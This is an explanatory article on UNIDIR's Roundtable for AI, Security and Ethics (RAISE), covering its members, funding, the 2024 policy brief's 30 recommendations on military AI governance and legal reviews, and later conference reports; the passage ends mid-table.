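# Reports and recommendations of UNIDIR's Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)

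## What RAISE is and what it has published

The Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE) is an international discussion group on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in security and defence. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) launched it with Microsoft in March 2024. Its members come from companies, universities, think tanks, ministries and humanitarian bodies. The group produces advice but cannot make rules. Most of its advice is in a September 2024 policy brief with 30 recommendations. In June 2026 UNIDIR added three reports on a conference it had held under RAISE's name.

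UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN, based in Geneva and funded almost entirely by voluntary contributions. The UNIDIR researcher Yasmin Afina likens it to a think tank in IGF's *Responsible AI in Security Governance, Risks and Innovation* (2025), the transcript of a session at the UN's yearly Internet Governance Forum. The institute is independent of the UN Secretariat and was founded in 1980 to supply states with evidence for their disarmament talks.

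### Why UNIDIR set it up

For years before RAISE began, governments at the UN discussed military AI mostly in terms of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which select and attack targets without further human action. Those talks take place in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. UNIDIR calls LAWS "a very specific subset of military AI", and armed forces use AI for much else. In a 2025 report, the United Nations Secretary-General noted that some states had already tested or fielded systems for sorting and analysing intelligence, for offensive and defensive cyber operations, and for simulation and training. The 2024 *Blueprint for Action* from REAIM, a summit series outside the UN, adds command and control, information management and logistics.

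Software that ranks possible targets for a commander to approve can influence who is attacked. But as long as a person makes the decision to strike, the software falls outside the usual definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems, and so outside the talks about them.

Until late 2024 these wider uses had no forum of their own at the UN. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly first took up military AI in its 2024 session, and earlier discussions took place in smaller groups of states outside the UN. The best known of these is REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain). States convened its summits in 2023, in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. In November 2023 the United States also issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which a growing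 number of other states endorsed.

UNIDIR's other reason was that companies hold much of the technology. Afina and Persi Paoli (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, the brief that came out of RAISE's first meeting, point out that a significant part of the research, development and investment sits in the private sector. (Giacomo Persi Paoli heads UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme, which runs RAISE.) They saw no established framework in which states and non-state actors could work together on AI in defence. Their case for one rests on several expected benefits:

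- States would get technical evidence, and so would adopt rules that militaries and developers can carry out.
- Engineers, lawyers, officers and diplomats would learn enough of each other's subjects to talk usefully.
- Companies would affirm a commitment to responsible innovation, and would learn what compliance requires of them.
- Civil society and researchers would bring scrutiny, and with it public trust.

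The claim about knowledge is the easiest to accept, since developers often find a system's faults before anyone else does. The claim about commitment is weaker, because Afina and Persi Paoli offer no evidence that companies behave more responsibly after joining such a forum. Critics also object to corporate involvement on other grounds.

UNIDIR's staff have kept to this reasoning since. In June 2026, UNIDIR (2026) described a divided debate in which people had treated military AI either as a matter of international law and global norms or as one of technical design and corporate governance. In Global Issues' *AI's ‘Oppenheimer moment’* (2025), Gosia Loy, co-deputy head of UNIDIR, called it "absolutely indispensable" to involve the technology community from the outset in designing the frameworks that will guide AI safety and security.

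### The law and the UN resolution behind the discussion

Much of RAISE's advice concerns international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Among other duties, IHL requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage. It also limits the choice of weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the protocol's member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law in some or all circumstances. Afina and Persi Paoli add that a single check may not be enough for an AI system whose behaviour can change afterwards.

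The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in the military domain, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (79/239), on 24 December 2024. In it, member states affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life, from early design to decommissioning. They asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and risks, focusing specifically on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and to invite views from industry, scientists and civil society. By then, RAISE had been working for nine months on the same two gaps, military AI beyond LAWS and the involvement of people outside government.

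The UN General Assembly's voting record shows 159 votes for the resolution, 2 against and 5 abstentions. The earlier committee vote was 165 to 2 with 6 abstentions, and the United Nations recorded North Korea and Russia as the two opponents. A follow-up resolution, 80/58, led to the first informal UN exchanges on the subject. GCSP's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) places them in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026.

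### From Bellagio to the conferences

RAISE first met in March 2024 at the Bellagio Center in Italy. According to UNIDIR, most participants came from industry and research, with a few from governments because the Seoul REAIM summit was approaching. Their aims were to review how armed forces and security services were using AI across sectors and regions, and to choose priority areas in which RAISE could develop specific guidance. They chose six: building a knowledge base, trust building, the human element, data practices, life cycle management and destabilization.

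The Bellagio meeting dealt mainly with military AI because diplomacy was advancing in that area, with the Seoul summit ahead and the American declaration gaining signatures. Afina and Persi Paoli planned to widen the scope gradually to national security, environmental security and human security. The scope has since widened somewhat, at least in the conference programmes, which have included cybersecurity and UN peacekeeping.

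A second roundtable followed in Seoul on 4–6 September 2024, just before the summit. UNIDIR's *The Second Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE)* (2024) gives its agenda as analysing current approaches to AI in defence, applying the six themes to real settings and agreeing a workplan. UNIDIR and Microsoft then co-hosted a session on the themes at the summit. On 24 October they presented RAISE to diplomats in New York at a side event of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

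The most visible activity since 2025 has been an open conference, UNIDIR's Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. The first, AISE25, took place in Geneva on 27–28 March 2025, with more than 500 people attending in person and another 6,000 online. The second, AISE26, took place on 18–19 June 2026, directly after the informal UN exchanges. Five RAISE members, including Michael Karimian of Microsoft and Alexi Drew of the International Committee of the Red Cross, sat on the jury that reviewed proposals for talks and posters at the first conference.

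RAISE is easy to confuse with UNIDIR's other work on military AI because the same staff often do both. UNIDIR now groups RAISE and the conferences under a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which launched on 17 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *UNIDIR launches platform for AI peace and security policy* (2026). UNIDIR's website menu lists them alongside a portal of national AI policies and a draft framework of responsible behaviour for industry. The framework, which UNIDIR is developing with the UN human rights office, is not a RAISE recommendation.

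### The members

*RAISE*, UNIDIR's web page for the roundtable, lists 26 members. Two are UNIDIR staff (Afina and Persi Paoli) and two work at Microsoft (Karimian and Kaja Ciglic). Four more work at Fujitsu, Hitachi America, the British AI-testing firm Advai and Cassi AI. Drew is from the Red Cross, Eric Mongelard from the UN human rights office, and Robert Wilson from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. The Chinese members are Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University and Jingjie He of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Others work at institutes or universities in India, Pakistan, Japan, Ecuador, Israel and the United Kingdom.

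RAISE's member list includes few serving officials. Eline Bötger works at the Dutch foreign ministry and Jamal Mohamed Hassan at Kenya's defence ministry. Pak Shun Ng is listed under a university but spoke at AISE25 for Singapore's defence ministry. Microsoft is the only large American AI developer represented on the list; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are absent. The list may understate the group's reach, since UNIDIR notes that some members have chosen to stay off it.

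Vadim Kozyulin, of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia, is perhaps the most significant participant, because Russia voted against the draft of resolution 79/239. By including a Russian academic alongside Microsoft and Tsinghua, RAISE has contacts that a coalition of like-minded states would lack. The drawback of this breadth is that membership commits nobody to anything. UNIDIR says that taking part neither confers nor implies a position on any security question, and Kozyulin's presence does not indicate that the Russian government supports RAISE's advice.

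### Who pays

The 2024 brief by Afina and Persi Paoli lists Microsoft and the governments of the Republic of Korea, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Switzerland, Norway, the Netherlands and Czechia as funders of UNIDIR's Security and Technology Programme. For RAISE itself, it names only the Republic of Korea and Microsoft. Two years later, *Benchmark I*, the first of the conference reports, by Afina and Mannsperger, credits France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, the Republic of Korea, Switzerland and Microsoft with supporting the programme's work on AI and autonomy. Advai also supported AISE25. Its head of defence, Ben Fawcett, is a RAISE member and presented the firm's evaluation product at AISE26.

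UNIDIR publishes what each donor gives. In 2024 Microsoft gave $215,000, by far the largest contribution from any private or non-state donor (UNIDIR, 2025). All such donors together supplied 2 per cent of donor revenue. UNIDIR's *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) lists $250,000 from Microsoft for 2025 and $30,000 for the first quarter of 2026. The 2025 contribution was about 2 per cent of the institute's total revenue of $12.7 million, and little more than half of what the Republic of Korea gave.

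Microsoft is therefore a minor donor to UNIDIR as a whole. The accounts break income down by donor but not by project, so they do not show whether Microsoft is also a minor donor to RAISE.

Funding has been a concern from early on. At the Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, He said that RAISE faced funding problems and recalled that, at the first RAISE meeting He attended, Afina had asked how to sustain the roundtable. UNIDIR's total revenue fell in 2025, from $14.3 million in 2024.

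### The publications and their standing

Four documents make up RAISE's main output:

- *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, by Afina and Persi Paoli, 5 September 2024. This is the 2024 brief, with the 30 recommendations.
- *Benchmark I: Governance*, by Afina and Jan Hendrik Mannsperger, June 2026.
- *Benchmark II: Technology*, by the same two authors, June 2026.
- *Benchmark III: Use cases*, June 2026.

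The date of the brief comes from UNIDIR's catalogue of 2024 publications (UNIDIR, 2025). The brief was published in the middle of the second roundtable, four days before the Seoul summit it was meant to inform. On the same day, UNIDIR released *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, a report on regional consultations that states held before the summit. That report covers related topics but is not a RAISE publication.

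The three Benchmark reports are the first set in a series that UNIDIR calls AISE Markers. They record where discussion stood at AISE25, as a starting point for AISE26. They are less closely linked to RAISE than the brief is. UNIDIR organised the conference mainly around the six Bellagio themes, but most of the material comes from speakers, many of whom are not members of the group. When Afina and Mannsperger describe China's view of export controls or Singapore's view of capacity-building, they are reporting what people argued in Geneva, which does not mean that RAISE shares those views.

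None of this is binding, so a government that ignores the advice breaks no undertaking. Under UNIDIR's standard notice, which appears in both the 2024 brief and *Benchmark I*, the views are the authors' sole responsibility and not necessarily those of the UN, UNIDIR or its sponsors. The participants at Bellagio agreed on the six priority areas as a basis for cooperation, but the brief that Afina and Persi Paoli then drafted carries no signatures and no record of a vote on the individual recommendations. The brief often uses "must" when addressing states or companies, but the word has no legal force.

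## The 2024 policy brief: six priority areas and 30 recommendations

The brief has a chapter on each of the six areas that RAISE chose at Bellagio. In each chapter, Afina and Persi Paoli describe a problem in about a page and then make four to seven recommendations. They direct some of these at states, companies or UNIDIR itself, but they don't specify who should carry out 19 of the 30.

### Knowledge base

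The UN expert group on LAWS faced disputes over definitions in its early years. Afina and Persi Paoli expect the same for military AI in general, because each state's legal tradition, strategy and culture shapes the terms it uses. They think universal definitions are unattainable and that endless argument about them would delay other work.

The brief recommends that UNIDIR write and keep updating a "living" lexicon showing how states, agencies and legal instruments define basic terms such as "autonomy", "automation" and "control". Two governments can both endorse "human control" when one means that a person approves every strike and the other means that a person sets limits for the mission beforehand. A lexicon could reveal this difference before they sign the same text. UNIDIR had already published a lexicon for space security in 2023.

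UNIDIR would also write a living taxonomy of the risks, harms and concerns that people raise in different regions and professions. It would use both documents to identify where states already agree enough for an international rule, and which questions need more work or should stay at national level. In the fourth recommendation, Afina and Persi Paoli ask states, companies and foundations to pay for the underlying research and meetings, with seed funding in 2024–2025 and longer-term support afterwards.

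These are the clearest recommendations in the brief, because they make one body responsible for delivering known products in a sensible order. But a lexicon can only show that two states disagree about "control", and the brief has no procedure for what they should do next.

### Trust building

Afina and Persi Paoli distinguish three kinds of trust:

- Trust in and among states. Governments need some confidence in each other before they can agree on rules, and the public needs confidence in its own government. Exchanging practices and adopting confidence-building measures would help.
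- Trust in the technology. A system has to be reliable and predictable in general, and also in the particular military setting where it will operate.
- Trust in people. This covers the operator, the commander's intent, and everyone who develops, tests, audits or sells the system.

The distinction is useful because each kind of trust needs different evidence. Good test results may justify trust in a target-recognition system, but a neighbouring state can learn little from them about how a commander intends to use it. Afina and Persi Paoli also want to publicise "success stories", such as the use of AI to monitor unexploded munitions. Such stories are weaker evidence than test results, since nobody collects the failures alongside them.

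The brief's recommendation on "red lines" covers unlawful uses and other serious concerns, including future scenarios with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. It calls for red lines to rest on specific evidence, so that exaggerated fears do not drive policy. That works for systems already in service, which produce test results and incident reports, but is harder to apply to AGI in war, which had no operational record in 2024. According to the research paper *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, many problems with military AI will become apparent only after failures have harmed people. The brief does not indicate how much evidence is enough, or whether forecasts count.

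Two linked recommendations concern international law. States should develop national positions on how it applies to military AI, and guidance, perhaps a manual, should set out the possible interpretations. Technical guidelines would then turn the legal duties into requirements that engineers can implement and test.

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives an example of what this could involve. In it, tests show that an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. A reviewer can then turn the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants into a checklist of speed, terrain and weather conditions for commanders. Other duties are harder to convert. A developer can specify how accurately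 software must estimate the number of people in a building, but an error rate can't be used to decide whether their deaths would be excessive for the military advantage of a particular attack. Buchan notes that commanders usually make such judgments in context.

The remaining recommendations on trust are to create incentives to comply, align public and private rules more closely, hold cross-sector dialogue, and establish mechanisms to monitor and enforce compliance. The dialogue would include tabletop exercises, in which soldiers, officials, companies and civil society talk through a scenario. Afina and Persi Paoli suggest international benchmarks for repeated legal reviews as an example of a compliance mechanism.

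### Why one legal review is not enough

A state normally reviews a weapon under Article 36 before fielding it. The reviewer examines the design, the test results and the expected use, and can approve the weapon, reject it or attach conditions. The approval is useful only while the weapon behaves as it did in the tests.

Afina and Persi Paoli therefore recommend repeated reviews of AI systems. Goussac and Liivoja (2026) explain in *Legal Reviews of Military AI* that suppliers increasingly deliver military AI as a service, and update or retrain it while armed forces are using it. Even without an update, performance can decline if field conditions differ from those in the training data.

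The brief's own example is less convincing. It is reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by pursuing rewards. Afina and Persi Paoli cite AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that developed strategies for the board game Go by playing against itself. But reinforcement learning is a training method, and a developer can stop the system's learning before delivery. Whether a system needs another review depends on what changes after approval, regardless of how it was trained.

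Afina and Persi Paoli do not specify how often reviews should happen or what should trigger one. In 2006 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) advised states to conduct a new review when they modify a weapon or when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Buchan argues that only a material change makes an existing weapon "new" under Article 36, and rejects the idea that states must review AI continuously. Under this test, a state must conduct another review if engineers modify its network defence software to pursue attackers into their own networks, but not if they make a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose a similar test in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), but concede that the boundary between significant and minor changes is hard to draw.

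Retraining is a difficult case for this test. A new version of a target-recognition model may do the same job as the old one but misidentify civilians more often, and nobody will know until someone tests it. The brief's advice would be more practical as a rule that armed forces test every version and conduct a full legal review when the results cross a set limit. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, an article on autonomous weapons, sets out something similar in three stages of review. The first informs designers of the law, the second determines legality before use, and the third monitors legality during use.

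Several practical obstacles remain:

- The ICRC holds that a state buying a weapon must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's view. But as Goussac and Liivoja point out, the developer often has most of the necessary data and expertise, and trade secrets or fear of liability may limit what it shares.
- More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, yet Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews at all. Most governments would have to start before they could repeat anything.
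- States disagree about what needs review. Buchan argues that it includes software that helps to select targets, such as Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems, but excludes mapping and navigation tools. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but conduct reviews as a matter of policy. Afina and Persi Paoli also appeal to the duty to "respect and ensure respect" for the Geneva Conventions, which is set out in the conventions themselves. Goussac and Liivoja argue that this duty also supports reviews by states outside the protocol, and that it suits systems that change after they are fielded. They add that a state can build confidence abroad by explaining how and when it conducts reviews, without disclosing the results.

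### The human element

Diplomats working on LAWS soon adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", and later added "human oversight" and humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Afina and Persi Paoli find no consensus on what these terms mean. They use "the human element" to cover the whole subject, including the design of an operator's screen, training, over-reliance on the machine and the delegation of decisions.

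Two of their five recommendations are for studies, one on how people improve or worsen a system's performance and where they can best intervene, and the other on how much human oversight international law requires in uses such as targeting. Afina and Persi Paoli also want budgets for developing, buying and maintaining a system to include the costs of the human element. They acknowledge that these costs can be very large and that some states may be unable to afford them. This is one of the more practical points in the brief, since operators can't oversee a system effectively if the ministry that bought it didn't pay to train them.

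The fourth recommendation is to create a global network of scientists and experts to develop test beds and other tools for making AI systems secure, controllable and explainable. Everyone would have affordable access to these tools. RAISE could help start the network. It would need considerable time and money, and the brief doesn't identify a funder. The fifth recommendation is to invest in training operators and commanders.

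### Data practices

The main concern here is bias. Afina and Persi Paoli give the example of carrying weapons, which means different things in different cultures. A system trained on data from one region might therefore mistake armed civilians in another for fighters. Off-the-shelf products pose a particular risk to militaries because the seller may have trained them on data that does not fit the buyer's purpose.

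The most useful of the six recommendations is for verifiable standards on where data comes from and how developers collect, process and store it. A ministry could write such standards into a contract and check that developers meet them. Outside checks would be harder, since armed forces and companies both have reasons to withhold data. Privacy-enhancing technologies, which Afina and Persi Paoli recommend studying, might help because they can let people train or audit a model with less exposure of the data.

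The brief also recommends human rights impact assessments alongside the repeated legal reviews. Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, and large-scale data collection can affect privacy and discourage people from speaking or associating freely. The other recommendations are a study of current data practices, a clearer division of duties between public and private bodies, and a platform for coordinating data governance.

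### Life cycle management

Different people can prevent harm at different stages of a system's life, and Afina and Persi Paoli want states, companies and researchers to have policies for every stage. They give particular attention to procurement, proposing guidelines that would list compliance criteria and set out what buyers and developers can expect of each other, from development to support after the sale.

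A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract, when it can still refuse the product. It could require the supplier to hand over test data for legal review and to give notice of every update. It could also demand proof that the system works with older equipment and has a backup in case it fails. Ministries already have the means to do much of this. *The Nuts and Bolts of the Governance of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Afina and Persi Paoli, 2025) lists procurement guidelines, military doctrine, standard operating procedures and after-action reports as existing tools that armed forces can apply to AI.

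The brief is most original on the end of a system's life, which Afina and Persi Paoli call "much underexplored". They warn that an owner may dispose of an old system by transferring it to someone who should not have it, and that the new owner may get an outdated system that behaves unpredictably because of how others used it. They therefore want sellers to be open about past use. They also recommend shared processes for identifying systems near the end of their life and managing or replacing them, for example through export controls.

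Export controls suit vehicles and missiles better than they suit software, which the seller can copy and keep. The brief has no advice on deleting models or their data, although REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* mentions procedures for deleting data.

### Destabilization

The last area is the broadest, covering arms races, the spread of AI to malicious actors, disinformation, cyberattacks and threats to critical infrastructure. Afina and Persi Paoli note that there is no consensus on what causes AI-related destabilization, how to respond to it, or what "stability" means. They see some common ground in shared fears, or "nightmare scenarios".

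The brief first recommends studying causes and responses. The second recommendation is to weigh the risk of harmful technology transfers against the need for fair access to AI, which, according to the brief, helps drive open-source AI. The fourth calls for another multi-stakeholder platform, possibly with a steering agency or task forces, to track new threats.

The third recommendation is for norms on the behaviour of states and others. These could be soft law, such as a code of conduct, or hard law in the form of a treaty "should there be appetite", and Afina and Persi Paoli do not choose between them. A treaty would bind the states that joined it, but companies and researchers could not normally become parties. A code could include them and would probably be quicker to agree. However, the brief also calls for direct consequences for irresponsible behaviour, which a voluntary code cannot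 easily impose.

Leaving the choice open a few days before a summit was probably prudent. Reuters' *South Korea summit drafts 'blueprint' for AI use in military* (2024) reports that about 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint, and that a similar number had endorsed a modest text without legal commitment the year before. Legal reviews cannot replace the choice because, as Goussac and Liivoja argue, a national review applies existing law and cannot settle which uses of military AI should be off limits.

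### How specific the advice is

The table lists all 30 recommendations by what each would mainly produce. Some would fit more than one category.

| Area | Recommendation | Main product | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Living lexicon | Document | UNIDIR |
| | Living taxonomy of risks | Document | UNIDIR |
| | List of agreements and disagreements | Document | UNIDIR |
| | Support for expert discussions | Forum | States, industry, foundations |
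| Trust | Incentives to comply | General aim | States |
| | Red lines | Rule or procedure | Not named |
| | Regulatory alignment | General aim | Public and private sectors |
| | Guidance and national positions on the law | Document | States |
| | Technical requirements drawn from law and ethics | Document | Not named |
| | Compliance mechanisms | Rule or procedure | Not named |
| | Cross-sector dialogue | Forum | States, companies, RAISE |
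| Human element | Study of the human element | Study | Not named |
| | Budgets that include its costs | General aim | Not named |
| | Study of legal requirements | Study | Not named |
| | Global expert network | Forum | RAISE, to help start it |
| | Literacy and training | General aim | Not named |
| Data | Study of data practices | Study | Not named |
| | Public–private roles and incentives | General aim | Public and private sectors |
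| | Data governance platform | Forum | Not named |
| | Verifiable standards | Document | Not named |
| | Repeated legal reviews and human rights assessments | Rule or procedure | Not named |
| | Study of complementary technologies | Study | Not named |
| Life cycle | Policies and strategies | Document | States, industry, researchers |
| | Procurement guidelines | Document | Not named |
| | Capacity-building and awareness | General aim | Not named |
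| | End-of-life processes | Rule or procedure | Not named |
| Destabilization | Study of causes and responses | Study | Not named |
| | Attention to technology transfer | General aim | Not named |
| | Norms and principles | Rule or procedure | Not named |
| | Platform on destabilization risks | Forum | Not named |

By this count, eight of the 30 recommendations would produce a document and five would produce a rule or procedure. Ten are for studies or forums, and seven are general aims whose completion would be hard to verify. The proposed forums overlap because the data platform, the destabilization platform and the expert network would all draw on the same kinds of people as RAISE.

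The recommendations include dates only for seed funding and do not specify any sums of money. The brief does not rank its six priority areas, so a ministry with a small budget cannot tell whether to start with procurement or with data standards. Some recommendations do depend on others. For instance, the technical requirements build on the legal guidance. The brief also provides no method for settling disagreements, which matters for a group with members from China, Russia and Western companies.

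Some of this is excusable given the brief's purpose. UNIDIR presented it as a foundation for later work, and it was written after a single meeting of a new group, for a summit where governments were still settling the agenda. Other texts from the same month are just as general. UNIDIR's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance* (2024) ends with priorities such as capacity-building and more research. The REAIM blueprint has 20 paragraphs and no deadlines or budgets. The brief offered diplomats more specific recommendations than the blueprint on legal reviews and disposal. The blueprint encourages "effective legal review procedures" but does not call for repeated reviews, and it has no separate provision on disposal.

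A broad list also lets governments with different concerns find something they can support. But many such lists already existed. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, by researchers at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, identified seven focus areas across existing initiatives, with considerable overlap. Another set of themes adds little unless someone turns it into usable guidance. In 2025, the team that wrote the brief made a similar complaint about the whole field, writing that details of how states would implement regulation were "consistently missing".

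The need for breadth does not explain why the brief gives no dates for UNIDIR's own work. Afina and Persi Paoli could not set deadlines for governments, but they could have proposed one for the lexicon and the taxonomy, even if it depended on funding.

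## What the 2025 conference reports added

The three Markers reports record what speakers argued at AISE25, not recommendations by RAISE. Afina and Mannsperger use footnotes to credit most of the arguments to named people. UNIDIR published all three reports on 16 June 2026, almost 15 months after the conference and two days before the next one began.

The summaries are selective. UNIDIR's *Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025* lists six ambassadors in its agenda for the panel on trust. Afina and Mannsperger cite those of China, the Netherlands, Pakistan and the Republic of Korea, but not those of France and Italy. They also paraphrase far more than they quote, so readers can't always tell where a speaker's argument ends and the drafters' begins. For example, two of the reports cite a talk by Joon Baek of Columbia University, scheduled for five minutes, as the source for long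 passages.

Even so, on several themes the speakers went further than the 2024 brief, which often stopped at calling for a study or a forum.

### Trust before verification

Baek explained that compliance with an arms control treaty is harder to check for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests and the production of nuclear material leave physical traces that outsiders can detect without the state's help. AI leaves no comparable trace. A drone that appears to act intelligently may contain no AI, and a large stock of chips does not prove that an army has put an AI system into service. To be certain, inspectors would need access to source code, training data and operating logs, which would be far more intrusive than existing arms control. Baek concluded that states must build trust first and verify later.

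Other speakers proposed first steps that require little disclosure. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, suggested that states share their methods for assessing risks and testing systems. Naveen Kumar Samuel Kori, of the Centre for Public Policy and Good Governance, wanted India and China to set up a joint body for AI-related issues on their border, where a misidentified movement could start a clash.

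In *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger also say informal talks between Chinese and American academics helped bring about a 2024 agreement between the two countries' presidents that humans should keep control of decisions about nuclear weapons. They offer no evidence of how the talks influenced the presidents, and nobody can verify whether either country is keeping the agreement.

Baek's order is too strict if "trust" means confidence in the other side's intentions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections because they lacked that confidence. Each side probably first needs only enough regular contact to believe that it can be a little more open without losing an advantage.

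Baek saw chips as the easiest part of AI to track, because they have serial numbers, come from a few manufacturers and already fall under export controls. But Shen Jian, a Chinese disarmament ambassador, told the same conference that China sees export controls as an attempt to contain its development. A tracking scheme built on export controls would therefore rely on one of the causes of the mistrust it was meant to reduce.

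The reports are also inconsistent about hardware. In *Benchmark III*, Afina and Mannsperger cite Baek's talk for the claim that the most capable models run on "widely available hardware". If that were true, tracking chips would achieve little. *Benchmark I* describes chips made by a few manufacturers and subject to export controls, which fits the largest models better. Small programs, such as one that recognises vehicles, need much less computing power, so chip tracking would miss a lot of battlefield software.

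### Testing, and what remains after retirement

Afina and Mannsperger, in *Benchmark II*, summarise a talk by Ben Fawcett of Advai, a testing firm that supported the conference. Fawcett distinguished three kinds of test. For software that finds tanks in drone footage, they would work roughly like this:

- Reliability testing checks whether the software performs as its maker claims, for instance whether it finds the promised share of tanks.
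- Robustness testing checks how it copes with inputs unlike its training data, such as tanks in snow when most of the training images show desert.
- Security testing checks whether an opponent can fool it on purpose, perhaps with decoys or painted patterns.

A system can pass one kind of test and fail another, and each kind requires different skills. Fawcett also warned that an attacker can benefit without breaking a system. A few planted errors might make commanders doubt its results and slow down, and a false detection could spread through allied intelligence networks before anyone noticed.

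Fawcett wanted testing to run throughout development, since engineers don't wait until a bridge is built to find out whether it stands. But AI systems are harder to predict than bridges, because engineers can calculate much of a bridge's strength from its materials and design. David Sully, Advai's chief executive, told the conference that AI systems can gain unexpected abilities as developers add data and computing power, which makes their failures hard to foresee. Early testing therefore can't replace thorough testing of the finished system or further tests after delivery.

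Alexa Timlick and Simon Polichinel von der Maase of the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) gave two examples of failure after delivery. A financial firm installed a software update on seven of its eight servers without checking that the job was complete, and disaster followed within 45 minutes. A public health system that was accurate at first later overestimated cases by 140 per cent. Arnaud Valli of the defence company Comand AI warned that when an army combines systems from several developers, commanders may be unable to predict how the combined system will behave, even if they understand each part.

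The 2024 brief's main concern about retiring AI systems was that they could reach the wrong owner. *Benchmark II* adds a concern about the information they still hold, drawing mainly on Alexi Drew of the Red Cross, who introduced the life cycle session. This information includes training data, operating logs and records of past decisions to attack. Deleting it would protect any secrets, but investigators may need it years later to establish who was responsible for an unlawful strike. Afina and Mannsperger call for an orderly process but do not specify what armed forces should keep, for how long, or who should hold it.

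Drexx Laggui, of the Philippine government's cybercrime centre, gave a reason to settle this early. An investigation into an AI-related incident begins with the purchase documents and test results, which investigators often cannot obtain because of military secrecy.

### Data, requirements and assurance

Jeroen van der Vlugt of the Dutch defence ministry estimated that data governance, meaning who is responsible for data and what rules they follow, takes up about 80 per cent of the effort needed to get an AI system working. Afina and Mannsperger give no method for the figure and are unclear about what it includes. Elsewhere, they write that most of the effort goes into making data accurate and representative. Cleaning and labelling images is different work from assigning responsibilities, so a ministry would need to know which the figure covers before using it to plan a budget.

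The Dutch defence ministry started with logistics because its business software already held orderly data, and left intelligence analysis and autonomous systems for later. Each command governs its own data within a central framework. After tens of thousands of military staff began using public chatbots on their own initiative, the ministry developed a version with no internet connection. Van der Vlugt gave the Goalkeeper gun on Dutch warships as an example of when to do without AI. It targets incoming missiles largely by itself, using an optimisation algorithm that is more reliable for this job than a more complex AI system would be.

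Events in Iran have since shown the harm that poor data can do. The United States used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps to identify targets, in its attack on 28 February 2026. One of the first day's strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children, while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports more than 170 dead. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the role of the software remains uncertain. But improving an algorithm would not help if its data described a building's former use.

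Kerstin Vignard and Jane Pinelis, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, distinguished "responsible AI" from assurance. Responsible AI sets the requirements for a system and the duties of the people around it, while assurance measures how far the system meets those requirements and communicates the result. Promises of responsible AI can't be checked without assurance, but if the requirements themselves are not responsible, a laboratory could competently certify that a system meets a harmful specification.

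Vignard and Pinelis preferred "trustworthy" to "trusted" as a goal. They defined a trustworthy system as one that, when used correctly, reliably does what it should and nothing it should not. They added that a system needs new assurance when it moves to a new setting. These criteria are easier to apply than the 2024 brief's broad category of trust in technology, but somebody still has to decide how reliable a system must be. Michael Karimian of Microsoft called for measurable thresholds. *Benchmark II* contains none and ends by putting the question to the next conference.

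### Why, how and when a person should be involved

The 2024 brief recommended studying how much human oversight the law requires. At AISE25, Afina argued that the law of armed conflict currently contains "no specific and precise obligation" for a human element. Jovana Davidovic of PRIO offered a way to write such an obligation. In Afina and Mannsperger's summary, a rule has to answer three questions:

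- What is the purpose? People may be there to prevent accidents, to make it clear who is responsible, to respect human dignity or to keep institutions stable.
- What type of involvement is it? A person may be able to stop the system (control), assess a particular case (judgment), think a decision through (deliberation) or make sure that the results match the commander's aims (intent).
- At what point does it happen? Armed forces can use AI at every stage of targeting, from setting the commander's aims, through finding and validating targets, to the strike and the assessment afterwards.

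For example, a hypothetical tool called Sorter might search drone images and intelligence reports for rocket launchers and give officers a ranked list of suspected sites. Under a rule that "a human must control Sorter", an officer could approve the whole list with one click. The table shows three hypothetical rules that are more exact.

| Purpose | Type | Point | Rule for Sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
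| Safety | Judgment | Target validation | An analyst compares each site with an image less than six hours old and rejects any that does not match. |
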